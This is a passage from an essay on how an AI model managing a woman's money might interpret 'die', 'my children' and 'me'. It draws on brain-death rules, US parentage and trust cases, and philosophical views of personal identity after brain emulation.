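Under Ana's instruction, her assistant stops running her affairs and her children inherit when she dies. The natural default is to count her as dead when doctors declare her dead under the law where she is. Most people expect doctors to make that judgement, and her bank and her children will need a death certificate anyway. This default also fits the instruction's likely purpose, because Ana kept the 6,000 dollars a month to live on and can't enjoy any of it after brain death.

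The choice of reading will usually make little difference, because hospitals generally remove the ventilator soon after declaring brain death, and the heart then stops. If the heart stops three days after the declaration, the brain and circulatory readings differ by about 600 dollars of Ana's money.

The difference becomes large in a case like Jahi's. If Ana's body lasted four and a half years on a ventilator, her monthly payments would total 324,000 dollars, and each child would inherit 288,000 instead of 450,000. This is most likely if she, or someone close to her, rejects brain death. If Ana had recorded a religious objection, she would have told everyone what she meant by "die", and her assistant should go on paying for her care, even in a state where she is legally dead, if it lawfully can. It should be more careful about relying on her children's opinion. Choi admits that relatives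 might favour an earlier or later death for selfish reasons, and each of Ana's children has 450,000 dollars at stake.

An instruction written before the change needs more thought. Suppose a man wrote in 1960, "Keep treating me until I die," and is now on a ventilator with no brain function. He can't have meant the Harvard criterion, which didn't exist yet, but he may not have meant the circulatory one either, because in every death he knew of, the heart and brain had failed together. If he wrote the note because he feared doctors would give up on him too soon, the circulatory reading protects him better. If he only wanted treatment while it could do him some good, treatment can stop at brain death. If nothing shows which he wanted, the assistant can reasonably follow current medical practice, since he was probably content to let doctors say when he had died. But it should describe this as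 a default, not as what his words meant all along.

Death as officially defined can also come too late for a person's purpose. Suppose Ana is in a vegetative state and her doctors are confident that she will never recover. She is legally alive, so her children can't inherit, even if she would have said that her life was over. Her assistant shouldn't adopt the higher-brain reading on its own to get round this, given how often doctors misjudge such patients. It may not need to, because US courts have long allowed doctors to withdraw feeding tubes from vegetative patients without classing them as dead. Ana's wishes about treatment can therefore be followed while "die" keeps its legal meaning. Her assistant could also cancel her gym membership and holiday bookings, because she can no longer use them.

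For other purposes, the legal definition treats a person as dead too early. A law that lets surgeons act promptly need not fit an instruction such as "Keep my sister on the line until I die." If the sister wanted to be there for the last heartbeat, an assistant that followed the legal definition would end her call when doctors declared brain death, perhaps hours too soon. The same problem can arise with inheritance. If a pregnant woman gave Ana's instruction and doctors supported her body after brain death, she could be legally dead for up to 107 days before her child was born. An assistant that divided her estate on the day of the declaration might leave out one of the children she meant to provide for.

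## Family: what parentage law did after assisted reproduction

Egg freezing, surrogacy and stored sperm have forced courts to answer two separate questions: who a child's legal parents are, and whom a particular person meant by a word such as "issue" or "descendants" in a trust. The answers can differ. A man may be the legal father of a daughter he never meant to leave anything to, and a woman may think of a stepson as her own without having any legal tie to him. Ana's assistant faces the second question, because it needs to know whom she meant by "my children", but legal parentage is still a sensible place to start, since most people who use the phrase mean their legal children.

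### Two women with proof of motherhood

The best-known dispute over legal motherhood reached the California Supreme Court in *Johnson v. Calvert* (Panelli, 1993). Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, a nurse, who agreed to carry an embryo made from the couple's egg and sperm and to give up any parental rights. The Calverts agreed to pay her $10,000. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy and each went to court. In September Johnson gave birth to a boy.

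California passed its Uniform Parentage Act in 1975, when surrogacy disputes were almost unknown, to end the legal distinction between children born inside and outside marriage. Under the act, a woman could prove that she was a child's "natural mother" by showing that she had given birth. The court held that she could also use a blood test, since men could prove fatherhood that way. Johnson had given birth, Calvert was genetically related to the child, and the act did not rank the two kinds of proof. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested recognising both women as mothers. The majority refused because it thought this would diminish Calvert's role.

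An old Latin maxim held that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. Panelli quoted a law professor who had noticed that this could mean either that carrying a child makes a woman its mother or that it is only perfect evidence of a genetic tie. Judges didn't have to choose between these readings while the woman who carried a child was always its genetic mother.

The majority broke the tie by asking which woman had intended to bring about the birth of a child and raise it as her own. The Calverts had started the process, and Johnson would never have carried the embryo if she had said at the start that she wanted to be the child's mother. The majority saw no reason for her later change of mind to matter.

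Panelli added that when a woman gives birth using a donor's egg and means to raise the child, she is the mother, so this rule does not favour genes over birth. The biology is the same as in the Calverts' case, with one woman supplying the egg and another carrying the baby, and only the plan for who will raise the child is different.

### Kennard's objections

Justice Joyce Kennard dissented. She agreed that both women had good claims under the act, but found nothing in it about intent, and she went through the majority's arguments for using it:

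- The majority said that the child would not exist without the Calverts' efforts. Kennard replied that he would not exist without Johnson's either.
- It quoted a suggestion that the people who first conceive the idea of a child deserve the credit for it. Kennard thought that this argument suited songs and inventions, which people can own.
- It relied on what the parties had bargained for. Kennard pointed out that courts do not force people to perform personal services, and should not order someone to hand over a child as they might order the delivery of "a truckload of nuts and bolts".
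- It expected intended parents to serve a child's interests well. Kennard accepted the aim, but could imagine an intended mother who was unstable or abused drugs, and a surrogate who would do better.

Kennard objected more broadly that the intent test devalues pregnancy, since a surrogate with no genetic tie will always lose to a genetic mother who planned to raise the child. She described the pregnant woman as "a conscious agent of creation no less than the genetic mother". She would have sent the case back for a judge to decide which outcome was best for the boy. The majority answered that her approach confuses parentage with custody and leaves a child's status uncertain while the adults litigate.

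Kennard seems right about causation, because both women were indispensable. The majority's better argument is that a baby needs someone to be responsible for it from birth, which favours a rule that people can apply in advance. But other rules can also be applied in advance. Kennard discussed a model law that made the woman who gives birth the mother unless a court had approved the surrogacy before conception. California had not adopted it, but under it Johnson would have been the mother, because nobody had asked a court for approval.

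### Parents with no biological tie

Five years later, in *John A. v. Buzzanca* (Sills, 1998), a California appeal court considered a couple with no biological tie to the child. Luanne and John Buzzanca had arranged for a surrogate to carry an embryo from unknown donors, and they separated before the birth of the child, Jaycee. Luanne wanted to be her mother, John denied being her father, and the surrogate made no claim. The trial judge reasoned that a mother must either give birth or supply the egg, and concluded that Jaycee had no legal parents.

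Sills reversed that decision by analogy with artificial insemination. In California, a husband who consented to his wife's insemination with a donor's sperm was already the legal father, and prosecutors could charge him if he failed to support the child. The Buzzancas had likewise consented to a procedure meant to produce a child for them to raise, so both were Jaycee's parents. John's lawyer said Luanne had promised to take on all the responsibility. Sills assumed this was true but held that it made no difference, because parents cannot bargain away a child's right to support. He expected the same disputes to arise from cloning and gene splicing.

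In these cases, "intent" therefore means what people planned before the pregnancy began, and it is a reason for holding them to that plan. The court made John a father when he plainly did not want to be one.

At first California's courts used intent only to break ties between birth and genetics. In 1994 an appeal court refused to use it against a surrogate who had also supplied the egg, because she was the mother by both birth and genetics. The California Court of Appeal went further in *Miles v. Gerstein* (2025). Sarah Miles had offered to have a baby for her neighbour, Jeffrey Gerstein, using her own egg and his sperm, under an unwritten agreement. Gerstein brought up the girl, who called Miles "Sarah", alone for seven years. When Miles then claimed to be a legal parent, the court held her to the agreement. It relied heavily on those seven years, so the decision may not help an intended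 father whose surrogate claims her genetic child at birth.

### Pennsylvania in 2025 and 2026

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted parentage by intent in March 2025. Chanel Glover and Nicole Junior were married when Glover conceived with her own egg and a donor's sperm. They had chosen the donor partly because he resembled Junior. Junior gave Glover hormone injections and went to appointments with her. Both signed affidavits saying they wanted Junior to adopt the child. They separated before the birth, and Glover called off the adoption.

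Dougherty (2025), in *Glover v. Junior*, explained why none of the existing routes to parentage worked. Junior had no biological tie to the child and no chance to adopt. The presumption that a spouse is a parent applied only while the marriage was intact. Estoppel, which holds people to their past conduct, required evidence about the child's interests, which was hard to supply because the litigation began before the birth. Contract law fitted badly because couples don't usually bargain with each other over having a baby.

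Dougherty then asked what parentage law was for, much as Thomasson recommends asking what a word lets people do. He found that it mainly protected children, by giving them stability and financial support, and that every route to parentage except biology already gave some weight to what the adults intended. The court therefore added a route under which two people are both parents if they shared an intention to conceive through assisted reproduction and raise the child together. Dougherty limited this rule to disputes between the intended parents. Disputes with a donor or surrogate still depend on contract, so the rule would not have decided the Calverts' case.

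In June 2026 a Pennsylvania appeal court applied the rule to two women who had never married. The birth mother in *C.M.D. v. H.M.* (Panella, 2026) said she had never meant to share parenthood with her former partner, but what she had written earlier counted against her. During the pregnancy she had written in a Valentine's card that "our little family grows", and seventeen days after the birth she had called her partner "an incredible mom" in a birthday card. She testified that she could not recall what she had meant in the Valentine's card, and the trial judge did not believe her.

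The cards were persuasive because she wrote them before she had any reason to deny what they said. An assistant trying to work out what Ana meant could look for similar evidence, such as how she described the baby to friends before anyone mentioned the inheritance.

### What Martin B. meant by "issue"

None of this settles whom a dead person wanted to benefit. On 31 December 1969 a man the court called Martin B. set up seven trusts. While his wife Abigail was alive, the trustees could pay capital to his "issue". After her death the rest would go to his issue or descendants, unless she chose who would receive it from among them and a few other permitted recipients.

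He had two sons, Lindsay and James. When James learned that he had Hodgkin's lymphoma, he stored semen at a laboratory and left instructions that his wife Nancy should control it if he died. James died childless in January 2001, and his father died six months later. Nancy used the semen to conceive two boys, born in October 2004 and August 2006. The trustees asked a New York court whether the boys were "issue" and "descendants".

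The judge in *Matter of Martin B.* (Roth, 2007) first looked for a statute, but neither New York nor the District of Columbia, whose laws governed the trusts, had one that dealt directly with children conceived after a parent's death. Both had older statutes that let "posthumous" children share in gifts to someone's issue. Read literally, these covered the boys, but Roth thought the legislators had probably been thinking only of children already in the womb when the father died. New York had recently barred children conceived after a parent's death from claiming the share that goes to children born after the parent made a will. That rule was meant to let executors settle estates quickly, and it did not apply to a grandfather's trust.

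Roth then looked to the *Restatement of Property*, an influential summary of US law, which had a draft rule for gifts to a group such as "my grandchildren". Unless the giver seemed to want something else, a child of assisted reproduction would count as the child of anyone who had consented to be its parent and then either acted as one or been prevented by death from doing so. James fitted that description. Roth took from this the principle that if someone considers a child their own, the law should too.

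But the money had come from Martin B., so his intention decided the question. Roth conceded that nobody could say he had contemplated such grandchildren in 1969. She looked instead at the overall plan of the trusts, which was to benefit his two sons and their families equally after Abigail's death. From this she concluded that he had "intended all members of his bloodline to receive their share", and held that both boys were issue and descendants.

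Roth discounted the old statutes because legislators had not foreseen such children, but she included the boys although their grandfather had not foreseen them either. The difference is that she had more than a single word to interpret in the trusts. Lindsay had two adult children, whereas James's side of the family would have had nobody to inherit if the boys had been excluded. That would have defeated the equal treatment of the two families.

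The word "bloodline" goes beyond that plan because it also requires a blood tie. If James had adopted a son, including him would have kept the two families equal, but he would not have been his grandfather's blood relative. Roth did not have to decide whether equality or blood mattered more, because the two boys in her case met both conditions.

### Deadlines

If children conceived after a death can inherit, the other heirs cannot know how much they will get until no more such children can be born. In Martin B.'s case, someone swore in an affidavit that the laboratory had destroyed the rest of James's sperm. Legislatures have usually dealt with this uncertainty by requiring the dead parent's consent and setting a deadline. In the 2017 version of the Uniform Parentage Act, a model law that states can adopt, the suggested deadline is 36 months after the death for the embryo to be in the womb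 or 45 months for the child to be born. The version that Roth discussed required consent but had no deadline.

None of these rules governed Martin B.'s trusts, but applying them to his grandsons shows how much they differ. The Louisiana and California rules are as Roth described them in 2007.

| Rule | Deadline after the parent's death | Elder boy (born after 45 months and 2 days) | Younger boy (born after 67 months) |
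|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Birth within three years | Too late | Too late |
| California | Conception within two years | Too late | Too late |
| Uniform Parentage Act, 2000 version | None | In time | In time |
| Uniform Parentage Act, 2017 version | In the womb within 36 months, or birth within 45 | Probably too late | Too late |

Under the 2017 version, the elder boy would have missed the deadline for birth by two days. He could have met the other deadline only if the embryo was in the womb at least 276 days before he was born, about ten days longer than the average time from conception to birth. The deadline exists so that trustees know when they can safely pay the other beneficiaries, not to decide whether a boy is someone's grandson.

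In Florida, by contrast, such a child could inherit only if the parent had provided for the child in a will. This rule mattered in *Astrue v. Capato*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2012. Robert Capato had stored sperm before treatment for cancer, and his wife gave birth to twins eighteen months after he died in Florida. She applied for the Social Security benefits that the government pays to a dead worker's children. The justices unanimously accepted the government's view that the twins qualified only if state law let them inherit from him without a will, which Florida's did not. The couple had told their lawyer that they wanted any future children treated like the existing ones, but Robert's will did not mention future children.

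Capato's twins lost and Martin B.'s grandsons won, although Capato's wishes were much clearer than Martin B.'s. The courts were answering different questions. In *Capato*, the Supreme Court was interpreting an act of Congress about public benefits, and one father's wishes could not change what the act meant. *Capato* would therefore be weak evidence about whom Ana meant by "my children", even if the third child was born long after her death.

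### A grantor's own use of the word

In October 2025 another New York judge had to decide whether adopted children were "issue", and found better evidence than Roth had. Isabel Stettinius Marsh had created the trust in *Matter of Loughlin (Marsh)* (Mella, 2025) in 1941 for her daughter Judith, and directed that the remainder go to Judith's issue. Judith adopted two infants in the 1950s and died in 2020. Nobody doubted that they were legally her children. But under the law of 1941, an adopted child generally could not take a trust's remainder from the people who would receive it if the adoptive parent died without issue. The trustee, JPMorgan Chase, would not pay the adopted children without a court's direction.

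That restriction did not apply if the grantor had wanted adopted children to inherit. Mella found evidence of this wish in a July 1972 court document, in which Marsh described the two as "the sole issue now living" of her daughter. The judge ordered the trustee to pay them the whole remainder in equal shares.

The document was written 31 years after the trust, so it is better evidence of what Marsh meant by "issue" in 1972 than of what she meant in 1941. A lawyer may also have chosen the word. But in 1941 she had no adopted grandchildren to consider, and the document is probably the best evidence anyone could have of whether she would have included them.

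Interpreting a word by its purpose can also exclude someone. In *Matter of Dwight* (Glen, 2012), Heather Aldrich Contreras claimed a ninth of the income from a 1971 trust for the grantor's "lawful issue". She said her father was a grandson of the grantor. That man had not married her mother, but he had named Contreras as his daughter in his will, and two aunts supported her claim although it would cost them money.

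Courts usually presume that a grantor knew the law in force when the trust was made. Glen called this a fiction and thought "lawful" was more likely to be boilerplate. She suggested that if the grantor did have a purpose, it may have been to spare the family the cost and unpleasantness of a dispute over who belonged to it. "Lawful" would then cover a child born outside marriage whose status was already settled, for example because the parents had formally acknowledged the father's paternity. Contreras would still have had to prove her status in court, so she lost. This is harsh, given how good her evidence was, but if the purpose was to avoid disputes, an exception for good evidence would have defeated it, just as reading Viktor's letters to find out why he wanted them burned would have defeated his instruction.

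### Ana's third child

Suppose Ana hired the surrogate herself and planned to raise the baby born from her stored eggs. In California she would be the legal mother, and it would be strange to exclude this child from what she meant by "my children", so the baby and Ana's two other children should get 300,000 dollars each. If she had instead donated the eggs to a woman who wanted a baby, that woman would be the mother, even though the baby's DNA could be the same, and Ana's two children should get 450,000 dollars each.

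Legal parentage is a less reliable guide to Ana's wishes if she changed her mind during the pregnancy. Suppose she and a partner arranged a surrogacy, then separated, and she wanted nothing more to do with it. A court might hold her to the original plan, as Sills did with John Buzzanca, and order her to support the child, but she might still not want the child to inherit. While she is alive, the assistant can ask her and have a lawyer make the instruction explicit. If the assistant does nothing, a court that later interprets "my children" will probably include the child.

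A child conceived after Ana's death could delay the final division of her estate. If she only stored eggs and never agreed to anyone's using them after she died, there is little reason to think she wanted another child, and most of these rules would not make her a parent. If she did agree in writing, the reasoning in *Martin B.* supports giving the child a share, because Ana's instruction treats her children equally. But the assistant would have to hold back a share in case a child arrived. Under a 45-month limit, each existing child would get 300,000 dollars at once and might wait nearly four years for the other 150,000. Ana said "then divide what is left", which suggests that she expected her children to get their money soon after she died. Her written agreement would therefore need to show that she wanted a later child to inherit before the assistant made the others wait that long.

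If the evidence about Ana's wishes is thin, Marsh's case suggests checking whether she listed her children on an insurance form or told a friend that she now had three. A remark like that would be stronger evidence than an inference from the general plan of her instruction, especially if she made it when no money depended on it.

### How far courts are a model for an assistant

In all three trust cases, the trustees wanted a judge's ruling before they paid a doubtful claimant. This is probably the easiest thing they did for an assistant to copy. A judge's decision binds the relatives who lose and protects the trustee who follows it. If Ana's assistant decides on its own that the baby is not her child and pays the other two $450,000 each, the baby's guardian can still sue, and by then the other two may have spent the money.

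Courts can also correct their mistakes. An appeal court gave Jaycee Buzzanca two parents after a trial judge had left her with none. In Glover's case, the trial judge found a contract that made Junior a parent, two of three appeal judges found no such contract, and a larger panel of the same court found that there was one. The Supreme Court then reached the same result without relying on a contract. Careful judges with all the evidence took almost three years to settle on a reason. An assistant that divides an estate on its first reading has no appeal process to correct its mistakes.

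Opposing arguments are less common in these cases than one might expect. Nobody contested Martin B.'s case or Marsh's. In Martin B.'s, the court appointed Mario Cuomo, a former governor of New York, as guardian to represent people who could not speak for themselves. An opponent might still have asked Roth why she wrote "bloodline" when the trusts only showed that Martin B. wanted to treat two families equally. Her decision is a useful example of reasoning from an overall plan, but weaker evidence that the reasoning would survive a determined challenge.

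Parentage decisions are the least useful model, because they serve other people as well as the person whose intention the court examines. Judges want children to be supported without taxpayers having to pay, and they hold adults to plans that others have relied on. These are good reasons to ignore a change of mind about being a parent, but they don't justify an assistant ignoring a change of mind about a gift, which Ana can normally make or withdraw while she is alive.

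An assistant should also be more candid than Roth, who wrote that the grantor "intended" a result he had never considered. She could more accurately have said that she was extending his plan to a new case, as judges openly do when they redirect an obsolete charitable gift under the doctrine of cy-près. If the assistant tells Ana's older children that she wanted the baby to have 300,000 dollars, they may think she said so. It should instead tell them that she always treated her children equally and left no sign that she would have excluded this one, so that they can correct it if they have a letter that shows otherwise.

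## Me: instructions after copying or emulation

Martin B.'s trustees had to work out whom he meant by "issue", but they knew who Martin B. was. If a company could copy minds, the identity of the person who gave an instruction might also become unclear. Suppose a company scans Ana's brain without harming her and starts an emulation. The emulation remembers her childhood, her children and the day she gave her assistant its instruction. Ana and the emulation each say "I am Ana" and ask for the 6,000 dollars a month that Ana has always drawn.

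"Me" becomes ambiguous after copying or emulation because two relations that used to go together no longer always do. One is identity, which holds only between a thing and itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes identity from being "the same person" in the looser sense of having kept one's character. Friends may call a woman a different person after an illness changes her character, but she still exists and still owns her house.

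The other relation is psychological continuity. A later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one if the later one's mental states depend largely, and in the right way, on the earlier one's. Memories and long-held beliefs are examples. Philosophers define continuity as a chain of these connections because people forget. A lawyer may remember paying a library fine as a student, then in old age remember her career but not the fine. If direct memory decided identity, the lawyer would be the same person as both the student and the old woman, but the student and the old woman would be different people, which is impossible.

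Identity differs from a chain of continuity because only the chain can fork. If Ana at home and the emulation were both identical to the woman who gave the instruction, they would be identical to each other. They aren't, because the company could switch off the emulation while Ana went on living. Until someone copies a mind, each person has at most one continuer, so speakers never have to choose whether "me" refers to identity or continuity.

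Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century explain survival by some form of psychological continuity, but they disagree about copying. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to another brain if a machine transferred all their mental states, while Peter Unger thinks they couldn't. So showing that Ana accepted a psychological theory isn't enough to establish the emulation's case.

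### One person, two successors

The philosopher Derek Parfit used a forked chain to argue that identity matters less than people suppose. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, borrows an operation that David Wiggins had imagined. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Real patients have survived the destruction of half their brain, so he would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. When both transplants work, there seem to be three possibilities:

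- He doesn't survive. But each transplant would have saved him on its own, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
- He survives as one of the two people. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other.
- He survives as both. Parfit takes this seriously, and imagines someone in a maths exam who disconnects the halves of their brain, tries a different method with each, and then reunites them and remembers both attempts. That would be one person with a divided mind. But Wiggins's two people could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, and it would be very strange to call them one person.

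Parfit solves this by giving up the question of identity. The man's relation to each successor would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed, so it must contain everything that matters in survival. Parfit compares the operation to a drug that doubles someone's years of life. Nobody would regard taking the drug as death, and division differs only in that the extra years run at the same time. There may be no answer to whether either successor *is* the original man, just as there may be none to whether England was the same nation after 1066.

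Others keep identity but add the condition that a later person is you only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with you at that time. On this "non-branching" view, the man survives if surgeons destroy half of his brain but not if they save both halves. If copying counts as continuity, the company would have ended Ana's existence by starting the emulation, without touching her. Her assistant might then conclude that it should pay each child 450,000 dollars, even if Ana, still at home, objected. To avoid this, the assistant could follow Parfit, who says that someone might lose their identity by multiplying, but that to treat this as death "is to confuse nought with two". It could then leave the estate alone, but there would still be nobody who counted as Ana for it to pay.

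Ana's case also differs from Wiggins's, in which the two successors are perfectly symmetrical. One of Ana's successors has her original brain and body, and the other has neither. That difference is a possible reason to say that she survives as only one of them, and Wiggins designed his case to exclude any such reason. Even if Parfit is right that she has as much reason to care about each successor as about her own future, there is still only one sum of 900,000 dollars.

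### Bodies

Animalists hold that people are biological organisms. The emulation isn't an organism, so on their view it isn't Ana, whatever it remembers. They would pay only the woman at home and let the children inherit when her body died.

Animalists' best-known argument is that a healthy human organism has a working brain and seems to think, so if Ana were something other than that organism, there would be two thinkers in her chair. It is hard to see how either could tell which one it was. Animalism also agrees with ordinary judgements about who is who, because in every real case where someone survives, an organism does too. But if surgeons moved Ana's brain into another woman's head, most animalists would say that Ana stayed behind with an empty skull, which they generally admit is hard to believe.

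The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most people are immediately drawn to psychological views of personal identity, then limits "most people" to Western philosophy teachers and students. This is an impression, not a survey result, and it rests on cases of brain transplants, which, unlike emulation, move living tissue. It would be a poor basis for guessing what Ana thinks.

Even with a correct theory of who Ana is, we wouldn't know whom she wanted to support. She could be an animalist and still want the emulation to have an income, as she might for a twin sister. She could also believe that the emulation would be her in every important respect, but prefer to leave the money to her children.

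### Two people all along

The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both identity and Parfit's view of what matters. He treated a person as a series of stages, and held that two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On his account, two people were present when Ana gave her instruction, sharing one body and one set of thoughts.

This makes "me" a problem even before the scan. *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983) argues that a thought the two people share can't be about one of them when she thinks it and about the other when the other thinks it. If they don't expect to divide, their "me" falsely presupposes that they are one person and refers to neither of them. The word "mother" failed in a similar way after egg donation.

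Lewis concludes that the shared wish to survive must be plural, either a weak wish that at least one of us survives or a strong wish that all of us do. He suggests a test for which one a person has, based on an insurance scheme in Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If you would be fairly satisfied with this, your wish is mainly the weak one, because only one of the two people who shared your life up to the recording would survive.

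Parfit objected that the one who dies doesn't get what she wanted, because someone else survives. Lewis answered that, before the recording, neither of them could have wanted survival for herself alone. His reply depends on his theory of stages, which many philosophers reject, but the insurance example is useful without it. An assistant could ask Ana, before the scan, whether she wants the emulation as a replacement in case she dies or as a second life alongside her own. An emulation living a second life needs an allowance from the start, but a replacement needs none while Ana is well.

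### Persons as conventions

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, argue that persons depend on conventions, much as nations do. A nation requires land and people, but also practices such as recognising borders. A person likewise requires a conscious being and practices such as caring about one's own future, giving credit for past actions and passing on property. These practices are settled for anyone whose body and mind continue together. When one continues without the other, the old practices don't cover the case and people have to adopt a new one.

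If so, the assistant can't find out who Ana is first and then decide whom to pay, because paying someone as Ana helps settle who Ana is. If the assistant paid the emulation for ten years and told the bank that it was Ana, the assistant would be helping to create the convention that the emulation's claim depended on.

Merricks's *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time* (2001) objects that nobody "honestly fears death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that a decree wouldn't destroy anyone, because the practices that matter most, such as concern for one's own future, would take a very long time to remove. Kovacs's *Diachronic Self-making* avoids the objection by defending a weaker view, on which conventions only select which of several existing things the word "I" refers to and don't create or destroy anything. The selection depends on what people think about themselves.

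*Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) distinguishes private from public conventions. If private attitudes determine whether the emulation is Ana, the assistant should find out whether she looked forward to waking up in the computer or thought of the emulation as someone else. If public practice determines it, the assistant should find out how banks and courts treat emulations, but they have no established practice. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller favour private attitudes, and think social practices matter only through their influence on these. The emulation starts with all of Ana's attitudes, but the two may diverge within weeks, so the best evidence of her private attitudes comes from before the scan.

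A convention can also lose support when scientists learn more. The physicist Adrian Kent gives the example of fatherhood in *Replication Ethics* (2019). Before genetics, if a woman had had several partners, people could reasonably have held that the father was whichever man accepted the role and was treated as the father. Genetics then added a fact that many people, though not all, came to care about. Kent suggests that a future science of consciousness might similarly change how people think about identity, perhaps leading them to conclude that a typical emulation isn't the person whose brain it copies. Ana's assistant should therefore prefer a monthly payment, which it can stop, to signing over half of her savings.

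### Selfish wishes

The computer scientist Wei Dai has suggested that human selfishness is an example of an ontological crisis. In everyday thinking, people divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and they care about themselves in a special way. Physics describes particles and has no separate category for the self. Dai compares people to a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, which has no category for coins. People avoid this problem by keeping their old categories for daily life and using physics only where it helps. Dai doubts this will still work if people can make many copies of themselves.

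One reader replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Another, in the discussion of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, saw no mystery. This reader argued that each person is connected only to their own nervous system, so they feel only their own pains and naturally care most about those.

Both replies seem right about ordinary life, where Ana could accept everything Parfit says and still want her own lunch. The replies also suggest that after the copying, Ana and the emulation will each feel only their own worries and will each want the money. But they don't show what Ana wanted before the copying, when there was only one nervous system and both futures were still ahead of her.

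Another comment in that discussion describes a case close to hers. Someone who cares only about themselves is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the original wants the chooser to give the other copy the two units, since both copies are part of the original's future. After the copying, the chooser cares only about itself, so it takes the one unit. The original therefore has a reason to settle the choice in advance.

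Suppose $1,000 a month would either buy Ana a slightly better car or let her emulation run at full speed instead of half speed. Before the scan, she might want the emulation to have the money, but a month later she might prefer the car. A plan she made before the scan is therefore better evidence of how she wanted to divide the money than what she or the emulation says afterwards, for the same reason that the Pennsylvania mother's Valentine's card was better evidence than her testimony. Whether Ana may later overrule that plan is a separate question about earlier and later selves.

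### How close emulation is

Ana's dispute is still hypothetical. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists three steps in building an emulation: recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring and modelling it digitally. By 2025 researchers had reconstructed insect brains and built prototype models. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human brain was still the ultimate goal.

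*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. The project's *Press & Media* page identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main bottleneck. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. However, checking makes up more than 95% of the mouse estimate, so the cost could fall a lot if software did most of that work, and AI has improved greatly since 2023.

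Electron microscopes image thin slices of dead tissue, so an emulation made from those images couldn't argue with a living Ana. If emulation arrives by that route, her assistant will first meet only one claimant to be Ana, and that claimant's original body will be dead. It therefore matters whether a preserved brain keeps what an emulation would need. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists about this. A later article, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, gives the number surveyed as 312. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports that 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory create an emulation from a preserved brain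 was about 40%.

Neuroscientists are more divided than the survey's median suggests. The median answer to the question about preserving at least some long-term memories was 41%, but *How likely is brain preservation to work?* shows answers clustering near 10% and 75%. The survey also provides little evidence about identity, because a neuroscientist who is confident that Ana's memories would survive could still think they would belong to somebody else.

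A chatbot trained on Ana's messages, like the one made from Viktor's, could claim her money much sooner than an emulation could. The Allen Institute explains that an emulation is meant to behave as it does for the same reasons the brain does, while a simulation only has to reproduce the behaviour. The chatbot might write "I am Ana" convincingly, but it would lack every memory and belief that she never put in writing. Its connection to her would be too weak to make it Ana under most psychological theories of identity, so the assistant can refuse it an allowance without deciding whether an emulation should have one.

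### Ana's two claimants

Suppose the technology arrives, and Ana and her emulation both ask for $6,000 a month. The assistant can tell them apart, but not by passwords or questions about her childhood, because both know the answers. The table compares three ways to pay, ignoring interest. Its fourth column assumes that Ana's body dies after five years and her two children inherit then.

| Rule | Monthly cost | How long 900,000 dollars lasts | Each child's share after five years | What supports the rule |
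|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 dollars to each | 12,000 | 75 months | 90,000 | Lewis's strong wish, or a wish to keep every successor as comfortable as Ana was |
| 3,000 dollars to each | 6,000 | 150 months | 270,000 | Parfit's view of what matters, with a fixed budget for "me" |
| 6,000 dollars to the biological Ana only | 6,000 | 150 months | 270,000 | Animalism, or a wish to cover food, housing and medical care |

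Splitting the payment equally between the two claimants costs the children no more than paying only the biological Ana, so the choice between those two rules affects only the claimants. Paying both in full costs each child 180,000 dollars over the five years.

One argument for paying both in full is that the money would still buy 150 months of living at Ana's usual standard, 75 for each, though it would run out in half the time. This resembles Parfit's drug, except that the extra years run at the same time. But Ana may have set the figure at 6,000 partly to protect what her children would receive. If she did, paying twice that would serve one of her purposes but defeat another.

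Giving each claimant half stays within the budget but may not fit their needs. Ana has to pay for food and her house, and 3,000 dollars a month may not be enough. The emulation needs computing power, which might cost more than that or much less. If it cost 1,000 dollars a month, the assistant could pay Ana in full and keep the emulation running for 7,000 in total, and the money would last almost 129 months. This fits the original purpose, "to live on", better than an equal split, although it would still cost the children some money.

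Any rule that pays each claimant separately becomes dangerous if emulations can copy themselves, because it rewards them for doing so. Kent points out that once someone has scanned a brain, making more copies would probably be much cheaper than scanning another. If the emulation made nine copies of itself, Ana would be one of eleven claimants. Paying all of them in full would use up the money in less than 14 months, and an equal split would leave her about 545 dollars a month. To remove this incentive, the assistant could set one allowance for Ana and one for the emulation and its copies to share. Some wills similarly divide money by branch of the family, so that a son with six children doesn't get more for his side than a son with one.

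Without evidence of what Ana wanted, the assistant should keep paying the biological Ana 6,000 dollars a month. Animalists count her as Ana, Lewis counts her as one of the two, and under our existing practices she already counts as the owner of the money. Parfit would say she has everything that matters in survival. On the non-branching view, she is not Ana if copying counts as continuity, but that result is hard to accept. The emulation's claim is much more disputed, and Ana can tell the assistant to share the money if she wants.

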